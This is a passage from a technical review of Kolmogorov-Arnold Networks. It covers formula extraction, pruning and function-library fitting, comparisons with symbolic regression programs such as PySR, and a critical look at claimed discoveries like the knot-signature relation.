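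Some claims about KANs overlook the difference between one layer and several. *SurvKAN* (2026) is an example from survival analysis, which predicts how long patients will live. Knottenbelt, McGough and colleagues had earlier proposed KANs as an interpretable method for this task in *CoxKAN* (2025). The SurvKAN model predicts the logarithm of a patient's momentary risk of death and takes time as one of its inputs, to avoid the usual assumption that a trait multiplies this risk by the same factor at all times. The paper also claims that clinicians can see from the one-variable functions how each trait affects risk over time. But a purely additive KAN would add a curve for time to a curve for each trait, so each trait would still multiply the risk by the same factor at all times. The network therefore has to combine time with the traits, and then no single curve shows a trait's effect. *A Structured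 Nonparametric Framework for Nonlinear Accelerated Failure Time Models (KAN-AFT)* (2025) also uses a hidden layer, so its first-layer curves have the same limitation.

### KANs against established additive models

Researchers who propose readable KANs for tabular data often compare them with other neural networks rather than GAMs. *KANFIS* (Yong, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes an additive KAN whose curves represent fuzzy categories such as "low" or "high". Its main comparison, which includes several medical datasets, is with MLPs, standard KANs and older fuzzy systems.

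The model's rules are also easy to misread. One rule for a power plant's output begins "if vacuum is low and pressure is medium and humidity is high", but its formula adds one term for each condition, with weights of 2.96, 0.14 and 0.16. Low vacuum therefore gives about 90% of the rule's full effect even if the other two conditions are false.

Cheon and colleagues tested their method, MJBoost, against the EBM. MJBoost adds up many small KANs, each with one hidden node and trained on the errors left by the previous ones. On 35 regression tasks, it had a significantly lower error than the EBM on 21 and a higher one on 2. This low error depended on the hidden nodes. On a set of seven datasets that partly overlaps with the 35, the additive spline part alone, which is in effect a one-layer KAN, had an error 76% higher on average than the full model.

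To make the result readable, MJBoost calculates each input's average effect over the values of the others, then the additional effect of each pair, and finally the remainder. For exp(x+y), with x and y spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, the average effect of x is about 1.18eˣ − 1.38, which is an exponential curve even though the function on the edge from x is a straight line. The two average effects account for 86% of the output's variance, and the pair effect for the other 14%. The method treats the inputs as independent, so with correlated inputs it also averages over combinations that never occur.

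On the typical task, curves and pair plots reproduced 99.2% of the variance of MJBoost's predictions. But much of MJBoost's advantage over the EBM came from the small remainder. In a check on one test split per task, the full model had a lower error than the EBM on 30 of the 35 tasks, while the curves and pair plots alone did so on only 16. The table gives the errors for two tasks.

| Task | Full MJBoost | Its curves and pair plots only | EBM |
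|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of an aircraft wing section (decibels) | 1.10 | 3.41 | 1.55 |
| House prices near Seattle (thousand dollars) | 100.2 | 104.1 | 105.3 |

A reader who looks only at the plots loses little on the house prices. On the wing noise, however, predictions from the plots alone are much less accurate than those of the EBM, which its own plots describe completely.

The classification results were mixed. On 32 two-class tasks, MJBoost was significantly better than the EBM on 3 and significantly worse on 8 by Cheon and colleagues' own test, though they describe it as "on par". On 11 tasks with three or more classes, its average error was lower than the EBM's on 8, significantly so on 4, and significantly higher on the other 3. It took about 60% more computing time than the EBM on the two-class tasks and almost four times as much on the others.

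## How is a formula read out of a trained network?

In a KAN with hidden nodes, the curve on an input means little without the curves that follow it. A formula avoids this problem by combining all the curves into one expression. Liu and colleagues obtain one by training the network with a penalty on unnecessary curves, pruning it, replacing each remaining curve with a named function, and retraining the constants.

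Their example is again exp(sin(πx)+y²). A [2,1,1] network is enough for it, but they assume the user does not know this and starts with a [2,5,1] network.

### Penalising unnecessary curves

The penalty depends on the L1 size of each edge function, which is its average absolute output over the N training examples:

|φ|₁ = (1/N) Σ_s |φ(x^(s))|

The size of a layer, |Φ|₁, is the sum of the sizes of its edges. If x and y are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the sine has a size of 0.64, the parabola 0.33 and the exponential 1.85, for a total of 2.82.

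Penalising this total pushes curves towards zero but does not prevent duplicates. Suppose the hidden node splits into two copies, each holding half of sin(πx)+y². Each outgoing edge doubles that value, applies the exponential and halves the result. The network now has six curves instead of three, but its output is the same and the sizes still add up to 2.82.

To discourage this, Liu and colleagues added the entropy penalty, which measures how evenly a layer's total size is spread over its edges:

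S(Φ) = −Σ (|φ|₁/|Φ|₁) · log(|φ|₁/|Φ|₁)

The entropy is zero when a single edge accounts for the whole size of the layer. Splitting the hidden node raises it by log 2, or about 0.69, in each of the two layers. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ(μ₁ Σ_l |Φ_l|₁ + μ₂ Σ_l S(Φ_l))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are usually 1 and λ sets the overall strength. In a test with five hidden nodes, Liu and colleagues found all five active at λ = 0, some of them nearly alike. At λ = 0.001 two remained, almost identical except for their sign, and at λ = 0.1 there was only one.

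### Pruning

After training, the program gives each hidden node two scores, the size of the largest curve entering it and the size of the largest curve leaving it. It deletes the node unless both scores exceed 0.01. In the example, this removes four of the five hidden nodes and leaves a [2,1,1] network.

*Hello, KAN!*, a tutorial for the software, reports one run with 1,000 training points. The test error (RMSE) was 0.131 after 20 training steps with the penalty, and 0.0048 after pruning and 50 further steps without the penalty.

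The fixed threshold is a weakness because the scale of a hidden node is arbitrary. If the hidden node held (sin(πx)+y²)/100 and the next curve scaled it back up, the incoming curves would have sizes of 0.0064 and 0.0033. The program would delete the node even though the whole output depends on it. Training is unlikely to shrink a node that much, but the L1 penalty does favor smaller values.

*KAN 2.0* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) replaced the L1 size with an attribution score, calculated backwards from the output. The output node has a score of 1. An edge's score is the score of the node it feeds into, multiplied by the standard deviation of the edge's output and divided by the standard deviation of the node's value. The score of any earlier node is the sum of its outgoing edges' scores. Rescaling a node changes both standard deviations by the same factor, so it no longer affects the scores.

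In a test on (x₁²+x₂²)² + (x₃²+x₄²)², where all four inputs matter equally, the L1 sizes made x₃ and x₄ look more important than x₁ and x₂, while the attribution scores were equal.

### Naming the curves

For each remaining curve, the program records the inputs x and outputs y. It then goes through a library of named functions f and looks for constants that satisfy

y ≈ c·f(ax+b) + d

The software searches a grid of values for a and b, by default between −10 and 10, finds c and d by linear regression, and scores each fit by R². In an example from its documentation, *kan package*, the curve on x scored 0.9994 for a sine, 0.92 for a Gaussian and 0.86 for tanh, so the sine was the clear choice.

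The tutorial uses a library of ten functions: x, x², x³, x⁴, exp, log, square root, tanh, sine and absolute value. The program chose the sine, x² and exp, each with an R² above 0.9999. These functions replaced the splines, leaving only constants to train. After another 50 steps, the test error had fallen from 0.0048 to about 10⁻¹⁰. The final formula in Liu and colleagues' version of the example is

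1.0·e^(1.0y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x))

A fall in the error to machine precision counts as the sign that the formula is correct. This test requires data without noise. If the measurements contain random errors of 1%, even the correct formula cannot predict them much more closely than that, and several wrong formulas may do about as well.

### One function, several diagrams

Of the two multiplication identities in the first section, the network that Liu and colleagues trained used 2xy = (x+y)² − (x²+y²). *KAN 2.0* describes a trained network that used the other one, xy = ((x+y)² − (x−y)²)/4, and calls this "far from obvious" from the diagram. The paper also gives an identity with logarithms, which holds when c is large enough to make x+c and y+c positive:

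xy = exp(log(x+c) + log(y+c)) − c(x+y) − c²

A [2,2,1] network can also implement this identity, with one hidden node adding the logarithms and the other adding x and y. The two curves leaving x could therefore be a line and a parabola, two lines, or a logarithm and a line.

All three versions simplify to xy if their constants are exact. With fitted constants, some terms may not cancel. For example, 0.251(x+y)² − 0.249(x−y)² simplifies to xy + 0.002x² + 0.002y², and the user has to decide whether the two small terms belong in the formula.

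The random seed can also affect which variables appear in the formula. *KAN 2.0* trained networks on the relativistic mass formula m = m₀/√(1−v²/c²), where c is the speed of light, with β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1−β²) as extra inputs. The simplest answer was therefore m₀γ. One seed led to this answer, but another produced a network that also used β. The two variables are easy to confuse because γ is close to 1+β²/2 at low speeds.

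To decide between β and γ, the team removed one variable at a time and retrained the network. The error was 6.5×10⁻⁴ without γ and 2.0×10⁻⁶ without β, so they kept γ. The software saves earlier versions of the network to make such comparisons easy, but the user still has to think of the alternatives to compare.

### Different functions, similar curves

Between −1 and 1, cosh x and 1+x²/2 differ by at most 0.043. The fitting step can also adjust the constants, and the closest curve of the form cx²+d differs from cosh x by at most about 0.0055.

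Fitting cosh to a parabola works even better, because (2/a²)(cosh(ax)−1) approaches x² as a shrinks. At a = 0.1, the two differ by less than 0.001 on this range. If a learned curve is slightly too steep at the ends, cosh will fit it better than the true parabola. One warning sign of this error is a pair of large terms that nearly cancel, as in 200·cosh(0.1y) − 200.

The *kan package* includes an example of this problem, with two nearly identical runs on exp(sin(πx)+y²). One uses the default function library, and the other uses a library of only exp, sine and x².

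| True function | Default library | R² | Three-function library | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | sine | 0.9995 | sine | 0.9994 |
| Parabola | cosh | 0.9978 | x² | 0.9963 |
| Exponential | arctan | 0.9997 | exp | 0.9980 |

With the default library, two of the three names were wrong, yet both had a higher R² than the correct names in the other run. Arctan can resemble an exponential because it curves upwards for negative inputs. Even at an R² of 0.998, the typical error is over 4% of the curve's standard deviation.

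The tutorial named the curves correctly, with much better fits. Unlike the documentation example, it retrained the network without the penalty before naming them. But its library also left out cosh and arctan, so it does not show whether better training alone would have prevented the mistake.

Sometimes researchers need outside knowledge to choose the right function for a curve. In *KAN 2.0*, the program had to match a curve in a formula for relativistic kinetic energy to a known function, and x^(1/2) fitted slightly better than the correct function, x^(−1/2). The researchers could reject x^(1/2) because they knew that the energy must grow without limit as the speed approaches that of light.

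The program in *KAN 2.0* also factors in simplicity when it ranks functions. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues switched this off in their experiments for *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026). They argue that hand-assigned simplicity scores can decide near-ties for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the whole network.

They also object to fitting each curve in isolation, because small errors can grow in later layers. They instead take the most important remaining edge and try each library function there, briefly retraining the whole network each time. They keep the function that gives the lowest error on separate validation data, then move to the next edge.

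This method needs a short training run for each function on each edge, so ten functions and three edges need 30 runs, and 100 edges would need 1,000. To reduce this computation, Sovrano and colleagues propose a second method that learns a weighting of the library functions on each edge during training, then keeps one function per edge. Both methods choose functions by their effect on the final prediction, which is a better criterion than the fit of a single curve. But they cannot distinguish between two functions that give equally good predictions on the available data.

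### Velocity addition

A network can also be hard to interpret because it is smaller than expected, as with the rule for adding velocities in the first section. Physicists simplify this rule with the identity

(u+v)/(1+uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. They call artanh u the rapidity. A [2,1,1] network could therefore represent the rule with three curves.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues misprinted artanh as arctan in the formula for adding relativistic velocities, and they corrected it in the ICLR version. For two velocities of half the speed of light, the correct formula gives 0.8 times the speed of light, while the misprinted one gives 0.73.

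Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity could discover it from a KAN. That person would have to recognise the artanh curve. The program could name the curve only if its function library included artanh, and the tutorial's library of ten functions does not include it.

The rapidity explanation also doesn't match the paper's own results, which list the pruned network's shape as [2,2,1]. That shape has two hidden nodes, but the rapidity formula needs only one, so the network may have computed the rule in another way. Having two layers is not enough to show that it used rapidity.

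### The user's choices

The procedure looks automatic in the tutorial, but the user makes at least five choices that can affect the formula.

| Choice | In the tutorial | What another choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting shape | [2,5,1] | Extra layers can leave a complicated network despite the penalty |
| Penalty | λ = 0.01, entropy weight 10 | A weak penalty leaves duplicate nodes |
| Random seed | 0 | Some seeds leave more nodes than necessary |
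| Library | Ten functions | Other functions may fit better but be wrong |
| Curves to name | All three | A curve without a name remains a spline |

The grid size, pruning threshold and number of training steps matter too. The entropy weight has no settled value, since it is usually 1 in the paper, 2 by default in the documentation and 10 in the tutorial.

In the example, the user can check every choice against the known answer, but a scientist studying an unknown law has only the prediction error and prior knowledge to go by. Getting the same formula from several seeds and libraries is better evidence than a single successful run.

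Leaving a curve unnamed can be the right choice. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on exp(J₀(20x)+y²), it learned the shape of the Bessel function J₀ without identifying the function. A person can still plot such a curve and use it for prediction.

### Multiplication nodes, trees and compiled formulas

*KAN 2.0* adds nodes that multiply their inputs. With one such node, a network trained on xy needs only straight lines on its edges, and the diagram shows the multiplication. This removes much of the ambiguity about products, but the user has to decide how many multiplication nodes to provide.

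Another tool converts a trained network into a tree that shows which variables combine first. It tests how the output changes when the inputs change:

- If ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero everywhere, f is a function of x plus a function of y.
- If the same derivative of log|f| is zero, f is a product of the two. For f = xy, the first derivative is 1 and the second is 0, so the tool reports a product.
- If some inputs affect f only through a single combination, such as x₂²+x₃², the direction of the gradient with respect to those inputs does not depend on the others.

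The tool repeats the last test on larger and larger groups of variables to build the tree. The user can then train a second KAN with the same structure, which leaves fewer possible diagrams.

The tests use only the network's outputs and derivatives, so they also work on MLPs. On two test functions, both a KAN and an MLP produced the correct tree after enough training.

According to the paper, the tree can depend on the seed and on the threshold for treating a derivative as zero. Second derivatives are also very sensitive to small ripples. Adding 0.01·sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its second derivative by up to 100. The wavy curves that KANs can learn from noisy data could therefore give a wrong tree.

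The *KAN 2.0* compiler does the reverse, turning a formula into a network. It breaks the formula into single operations and arranges them in layers, adding edges that pass values along unchanged where needed. It worked on all 120 equations in the Feynman collection. A scientist can compile a known law, add more nodes and edges, and train the network on new data to see where the law needs correcting.

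Starting from a known law can also trap the network near it. In a test on the stress in a deformed material, a network that started from an approximate linear law kept that law and added small, incorrect terms, with a final error of 7×10⁻³. A network that started from random curves found the correct formula, with an error of 6×10⁻⁹.

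## How often is the formula right, and do symbolic regression programs do better?

Symbolic regression programs search for a formula directly, without first training a network whose curves someone then has to match to known functions. They are older than KANs, and a scientist who only wants a formula can use either.

### How the programs search

PySR, a program by Miles Cranmer, uses genetic search. The user first chooses which operations may appear in the formulas. PySR starts with many short random formulas, such as x+y or 3·sin(x), and scores each one against the data. It then copies the better formulas with random changes, such as replacing a plus with a times or swapping in part of another formula, and drops the worse ones. A separate step adjusts the constants. After many rounds, PySR returns the best formula it has found at each length.

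AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, first tries to split the problem into smaller ones. (Tegmark later co-wrote the KAN paper.) It trains an ordinary network to fill in values between the data points, then checks the network for structures that are common in physics. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025), in *KAN-SR*, summarise the tests. To look for a product, the program holds some variables at their averages. If f = xy and the averages are 2 and 3, then

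f(x,3)·f(2,y)/f(2,3) = 3x·2y/6 = xy

This matches the function everywhere, so the program can search for a formula in x and a formula in y separately. The test for a sum fails because it gives 3x+2y−6, which is 16 at x=4 and y=5 instead of the true value of 20. Another test adds the same amount to two inputs. If the output stays the same, only their difference matters, so the program can replace them with one variable. The *KAN 2.0* tree converter uses derivatives to look for similar structures.

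### What counts as success

The strictest score is the recovery rate, the share of problems for which the program finds the formula that generated the data. Computer algebra software checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, but it sometimes misses a match. *ERBench* (2026), a collection of test problems, therefore treats the rate of confirmed matches as a lower bound and adds an upper bound that also counts correct formulas the software fails to confirm.

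SRBench, a widely used collection from 2021, has 130 problems with known formulas and 122 without, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). A recovery rate can be calculated only for the problems with known formulas. SRBench counts a formula as correct even if it differs from the true one by an added constant or a constant factor.

Researchers also report the error on data kept out of training, the length of the formula, and how far recovery drops when they add noise. They often measure length by counting operations, variables and constants, so xy+2 has a length of five. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) also gives partial credit using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of variables and operations that two formulas share by the number that appear in either. If the true formula is x·sin(y) and the program finds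 x+sin(y), the index is 3/5, although the two formulas behave quite differently.

### The case against the programs

Liu and colleagues argued that symbolic regression programs are brittle, give the user no helpful intermediate results when they fail, and cannot find a function missing from their library. A KAN changes gradually during training, and it can learn a function that isn't in its library, as it did with the Bessel function.

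The complaint about intermediate results does not apply to PySR, which returns a list of formulas. A search that misses the true formula can still return a very accurate one. In one problem that *AutoSR* (2026) reports, the best earlier program returned the wrong formula with a mean squared error of 4.7×10⁻⁶. However, these programs lack a diagram in which the user can inspect and edit part of a solution.

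The complaint about libraries also applies to KANs when someone wants a formula. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) point out that PySR and AI Feynman need a list of allowed operations, and that a KAN's function library plays the same role. A KAN can still make predictions with a curve that has no formula, but that curve may not be the missing function. Bagrow and Bongard trained networks on sin(x)/x and left 1/x out of the library. In their variant of the KAN, which combines splines with library functions, a spline learned 1/x almost exactly in three of five runs, while the splines of an ordinary KAN never did.

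### How brittle is extraction from a KAN?

The standard procedure names each curve separately, which is fragile because several functions may fit a curve about equally well and small errors can grow in later layers. For example, if a node's value is near 5 and the next function is an exponential, an error of 0.05 changes the output by about 7.6. Sovrano and colleagues add that the search for the constants in c·f(ax+b)+d can give different results depending on its starting values.

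They tested their in-context method, which tries each function inside the network, on ten Feynman formulas with a library of 25 functions. Starting from one reference configuration, they varied the width of the hidden layer from 5 to 100, the strength of the sparsity penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the number of pruning rounds from one to five. The table gives median test errors (mean squared error) for four of the formulas.

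| Formula | Standard procedure | Best method | What the best method was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, μN | 9.49 | 0.021 | In context, Gaussian curves |
| Kinetic energy in three dimensions | 69.4 | 0.64 | In context, splines |
| Gravity between two bodies | 0.099 | 0.00025 | In context, splines |
| Field of an electric dipole | 0.0026 | 0.0022 | Separate fitting, Gaussian curves |

Choosing functions in context gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, separate fitting did best when the KAN used FastKAN's Gaussian curves instead of splines.

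The standard procedure did poorly on friction even though the formula is only a product of two numbers. Both numbers run from 1 to 5 in the Feynman collection, so their product has a variance of about 26. With an error of 9.49, the typical formula from the standard procedure missed more than a third of that variation. Changing only the random seed could also have a large effect. On kinetic energy, the standard procedure's error over three seeds averaged 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210, while the in-context method's error averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The charge of brittleness therefore applies at least as much to the KAN procedure of 2024.

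The improvement takes a lot of computation. Testing 25 functions for 100 steps each takes 2,500 training steps per edge, while an ordinary training stage in the study took 200 steps in total. The faster method, which learns a weighting of the functions during training, failed in every run on two of the ten formulas at the reference setting. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that pruning removed the right functions before the weights had settled.

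They measured prediction error rather than exact recovery and did not run PySR. Their data come from exact formulas, so the correct formula with the correct constants would have an error close to zero. Even the best method had a median error of 0.021, so it did not typically return exactly μN.

Better fitting cannot help much if the curves resemble no named function. Bagrow and Bongard measured how common this is by training networks of three shapes on ten formulas from the Nguyen collection, another standard set. The ordinary KAN's error was at most 1% of the target's standard deviation in 29 of the 30 combinations. In networks with one hidden layer of three nodes, the median share of important curves that a single library function could match to within 1% of the curve's own standard deviation, equivalent to an R² of 0.9999, was 0%. With a tolerance of 10%, it was 45%. Most of these networks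 computed a simple formula accurately using curves that did not closely match any function in the library.

### Choosing the functions during training

Bagrow and Bongard's variant places the library functions on the edges from the start, next to a spline. Each has a gate that training can open or close, and a penalty closes the gates of those that contribute little. In the same networks, the median share of curves that matched a single function to within 1% rose from 0% to 58%. But the variant reached a low error in only 23 of the 30 combinations. Even if every curve matched a simple function, the combined formula could be too long to read.

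*Symbolic-KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the spline. Each unit has several candidate connections, and each connection applies a mixture of library functions to a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. During training, each mixture gradually narrows to one function, and each unit keeps one connection. The unit then computes A·f(γs+β)+B, where f is the remaining function and s is the weighted sum. A final round of training adjusts the constants.

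Symbolic-KAN produces a formula as soon as training ends, without a separate step to match learned curves to known functions. But each of its units applies a function to a weighted sum, which makes it an MLP node with its own choice of activation function. A KAN applies its functions before adding, so Symbolic-KAN is closer to the learnable activation networks that Liu and colleagues had rejected as hard to read.

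On x², the method correctly kept a straight line followed by a square. On a harder target, sin(3x)/(1+x²) + 0.4·cos(5x), the relative error was 0.8%, but the final network used the right kinds of functions and combined them incorrectly. It added a cosine and a curve of the form 1/(1+x²), each applied to a combination of sines, whereas the true formula multiplies a sine by 1/(1+x²).

Faroughi and colleagues also tested a reaction–diffusion equation whose solution is sin³(6x). This equals ¾·sin(6x) − ¼·sin(18x), so one layer with two sine units could represent it exactly. The trained network used four layers of six units, with sines, cosines, exponentials, squares and straight lines, and had an error of 0.06%. When they doubled the range of x, training produced a different set of functions, mostly sines and cosines, and the error was 0.9%. Faroughi and colleagues took the growing share of sines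 as a sign that the network "progressively uncovers the correct functional representation". But getting two different 24-unit formulas for the same short expression is evidence that the network approximated the solution well, not that it recovered the formula.

The method did well at approximation. On the wider range, the two networks that Faroughi and colleagues compared it with had errors of about 21%. It also estimated the strength of the reaction as 0.6985, close to the true value of 0.7. In this test and in one on the Van der Pol oscillator, they supplied the form of the governing equation, so the network only had to find the constants. They did not compare the method with PySR or a similar program.

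### KANs against PySR

There are few direct comparisons between KANs and symbolic regression programs. The largest recent one, by Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, used 120 Feynman formulas with realistic ranges for the variables. A second version of the collection adds irrelevant inputs. The table gives the share of formulas recovered.

| Formulas | KAN-SR | PySR | AI Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 60.0% | 30.0% |
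| Medium | 60.0% | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| Hard | 12.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Easy, irrelevant inputs | 86.7% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Medium, irrelevant inputs | 55.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Hard, irrelevant inputs | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

KAN-SR recovered 58 of the 120 formulas and PySR recovered 32. With irrelevant inputs, KAN-SR recovered 53 and PySR recovered 8. KAN-SR's recovery fell to 28 formulas when the researchers added random errors equal to 10% of the typical size of the output. They don't report how the other programs performed with these errors.

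These rates are impressive, but KANs are only one part of KAN-SR. The program begins with a brute-force search through simple products and fractions, and stops if one of them fits. Otherwise, it trains single-layer KANs whose units either add or multiply their curves. If these fail, it splits the problem with AI Feynman's tests or transforms the output, for example by taking its logarithm. Many physics formulas are products or fractions, but Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez do not say how many the program solved before it trained any KAN. AI Feynman recovered only 11 formulas with the same splitting tests, so the other steps helped, but the experiment does not show which ones.

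The comparison with PySR is also indirect, because the researchers took the other programs' results from an earlier study. They did not report running times or results from several seeds, and they tuned KAN-SR's preference for simple functions during the experiments. They acknowledge that when the answer lies outside KAN-SR's limited search space, it often fails to find even a well-fitting formula, while other methods may still find one.

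A second comparison involves just four data points. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, looked for a known formula for the masses of a family of particles called the baryon octet:

M = aY + b[I(I+1) − Y²/4] + c

I and Y are isospin and hypercharge, two numbers that physicists use to classify particles. The KAN's formula had an error (RMSE) of 1.10 MeV, compared with 3.18 MeV for PySR's. He and colleagues conclude that the KAN recovered the law and PySR did not.

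The algebra shows, however, that PySR had found the law in a shorter form. It returned 80I² − 189.5Y + 1111.5. All four particles satisfy Y² = 4(I − I²), a relation that He and colleagues themselves used to rearrange the KAN's formula. With this relation, 40[I(I+1) − Y²/4] becomes 80I². PySR's formula gives the same predictions as He and colleagues' direct fit of the standard formula, with the same error of 3.18 MeV.

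The KAN's formula is the law plus an extra term of about −7.2Y². The extra term gives it four adjustable coefficients, enough to fit any four masses exactly, so the lower error isn't evidence that the term is real. When He and colleagues gave PySR more inputs, its error fell to 0.75 MeV, the lowest of all the formulas, but its formula now included I³ and I³Y and was the furthest from the law.

### A good fit and the right law

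A formula approximates the data if its predictions are close over some range, but it identifies the law only if it is the formula that produced the data. In the previous section's example, a fitted parabola is almost indistinguishable from cosh x between −1 and 1, but at x = 5 it gives 14.6, while cosh x is 74.2.

Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez report a more realistic case. They simulated a fermentation tank in which the biomass X feeds on a substrate S and grows at the rate

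30.87·X·S / ((X+121.87)(S+105.4))

KAN-SR found the formula 0.25·X·S/(S+103.51) from noisy simulated measurements, where X is biomass and S is substrate. This formula leaves out the factor that slows growth when biomass is high. Its predictions still matched the test runs closely, because the tanks never held much biomass. Each run started with at most 0.4 units of biomass and 90 of substrate, enough to produce about 6 more units of biomass. The missing factor reduces growth by only about 5% at that level, though it would halve growth at 122 units.

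The test runs started from the same range of conditions as the training runs, so they could not expose the error. A run that began with much more biomass would have exposed it. Researchers can catch such errors by testing the formula on a held-out range, which covers conditions outside those used for training. This is a harder test than a random split, which puts similar points in the training and test sets.

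He and colleagues ran such a test on another particle family, the baryon decuplet. They trained a KAN on three particles with hypercharge from −1 to 1, then used it to predict the mass of the omega baryon, whose hypercharge is −2. It predicted 1,679 MeV, and the measured mass is 1,672 MeV. This is better evidence than their octet result, for which they copied each of the four masses 1,000 times, so a test set could contain nothing new. But a straight line through the three training masses gives 1,684 MeV, so the prediction hardly required a KAN.

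Testing on a held-out range can rule out a wrong formula, but measuring how often a method finds the right one requires data whose formula is already known. Researchers generate such data from formulas they choose, matching the real problem's noise level and number of points, and run the method with a fixed library and several seeds. They then count how often it returns the correct formula and how often it returns a wrong one that fits well.

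Famous formulas are a poor choice for such tests if a program may have memorised them. Newly invented formulas would avoid this problem. *AutoSR* describes a program that recovered the formula in three selected problems on which twelve earlier systems had all failed, taking 9 to 33 minutes on each, but it also reports that memorised scientific knowledge may have contributed.

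## What has it discovered in science?

A discovery is a previously unknown relation that holds on new data, so recovering a known formula is a test of the method, not a discovery. To judge a claimed discovery, it helps to ask whether the researchers already knew the answer, how much they steered the network, and whether a simpler method would have found the same thing.

### Knots and the natural slope

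A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop deforms without being cut. One invariant, the signature σ, is an even integer that comes from algebra. Others come from the hyperbolic geometry of the space around the knot. Until 2021 nobody had connected the signature to this geometry.

The connection involves the surface of a tube around the knot. Cut open and laid flat, this surface is a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot and is a positive number. The other side runs around the knot and is a complex number, μ = μ_r + iμ_i. The natural slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle:

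slope = λμ_r / (μ_r² + μ_i²)

The natural slope of a hyperbolic knot is close to twice its signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples.

| Knot | λ | μ | Natural slope | 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 |

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from DeepMind and two universities used an MLP to help find the relation. They trained the network to predict the signature from geometric invariants, and its accuracy showed that some relation existed. They then measured how strongly the output responded to small changes in each input. It responded most to λ, μ_r and μ_i, and a second network given only these three inputs was almost as accurate.

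The mathematicians then combined the three inputs into the natural slope and conjectured that the gap between 2σ and the slope is at most a constant times the knot's hyperbolic volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but the team then constructed counterexamples. They finally proved a theorem in which the volume is divided by the cube of another invariant, the injectivity radius.

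### The same problem with a KAN

Liu and colleagues returned to the problem in 2024, when the answer was already known. Their KAN, of shape [17,1,14], took 17 invariants as input and had one output for each possible signature. Its 31 edges had six coefficients each, or about 200 parameters in total. It reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's MLP, which had about 300,000 parameters.

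DeepMind's network was far larger than the problem required, and most of the KAN's reduction in parameters can be matched by using a smaller MLP. A laboratory at Georgia Tech soon found that an MLP with only 60 parameters reaches 80%, an unpublished result that Liu and colleagues report themselves. An MLP of the KAN's own shape would have 31 weights and 15 constants, so 60 parameters is about the expected size for a very small network.

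The KAN's diagram showed at a glance that the signature depends mostly on μ_r and slightly on μ_i and λ. Liu and colleagues contrast this with DeepMind's analysis, which they read as ranking μ_i first. In their own tests, μ_r alone gave 65.0% accuracy and μ_i alone 43.8%. But Davies and colleagues write in the paper with the proof that they defined the slope after noticing a nonlinear relation between the signature and μ_r, so the mathematicians had not missed μ_r.

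Liu and colleagues also extracted formulas. The last column shows how closely each one follows the natural slope, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Source | Formula | Accuracy | r² with slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | λμ_r / (μ_r² + μ_i²) | 83.1% | 1 |
| KAN [3,1] | Sum of three curves | 62.6% | 0.897 |
| KAN [3,1,1] | Tangent of nested exponentials | 71.9% | 0.934 |
| KAN [3,2,1] | Nested exponentials, sines, tangents | 84.0% | 0.997 |
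| KAN [3,2,1], refitted as a ratio | 4.76λμ_r / (3.09μ_i + 6.05μ_r² + 3.54μ_i²) | 82.8% | 0.997 |
| One KAN divided by another | Ratio without μ_i | 77.8% | 0.977 |

The most accurate automatic formula matches the slope almost perfectly, but it takes four lines to print and nothing in it suggests a parallelogram. A recognisable formula appeared only when the researchers assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials, which the natural slope is. For the two knots above, this formula gives 1.36 and −13.6, both about three quarters of the slope. To recover the slope from it, a mathematician who had never seen the slope would still have to drop one term and make two unequal coefficients equal.

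The formula without μ_i uses fewer inputs but is further from the law. Its denominator contains the term 5.36(1−0.04λ)², which is smallest at λ = 25. The formula's value therefore shrinks as λ rises above 25, while the natural slope keeps growing in proportion to λ.

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argued more than two years before KANs appeared that a simpler method would have been enough. The relation was simple, only three of about twelve inputs mattered, and there were 2.7 million examples. According to Davis, conventional statistics would probably have found the three variables, and the slope alone predicted the signature as accurately as DeepMind's whole network. Davis did not run such an analysis, but the success of the 60-parameter MLP makes the argument more convincing, and it applies to KANs as much as to DeepMind's MLP.

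### Searching without a target

DeepMind's team had to decide which invariant to predict. With 18 invariants, there are 262,142 ways to divide them into inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues avoided the choice by training a KAN to tell real knots from fake ones, which they made by shuffling each invariant's values among the knots. Shuffling keeps the distribution of each invariant's values but destroys its relations to the others. If the network can tell real from fake, it must have learned some relation among the invariants.

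The KAN had the shape [18,1,1], with a narrow bell curve fixed on its last edge, so the output is close to 1 only when the sum at the hidden node is near zero. Training therefore fits 18 curves to add up to zero on real knots. The researchers trained 200 networks, and their solutions fell into three groups.

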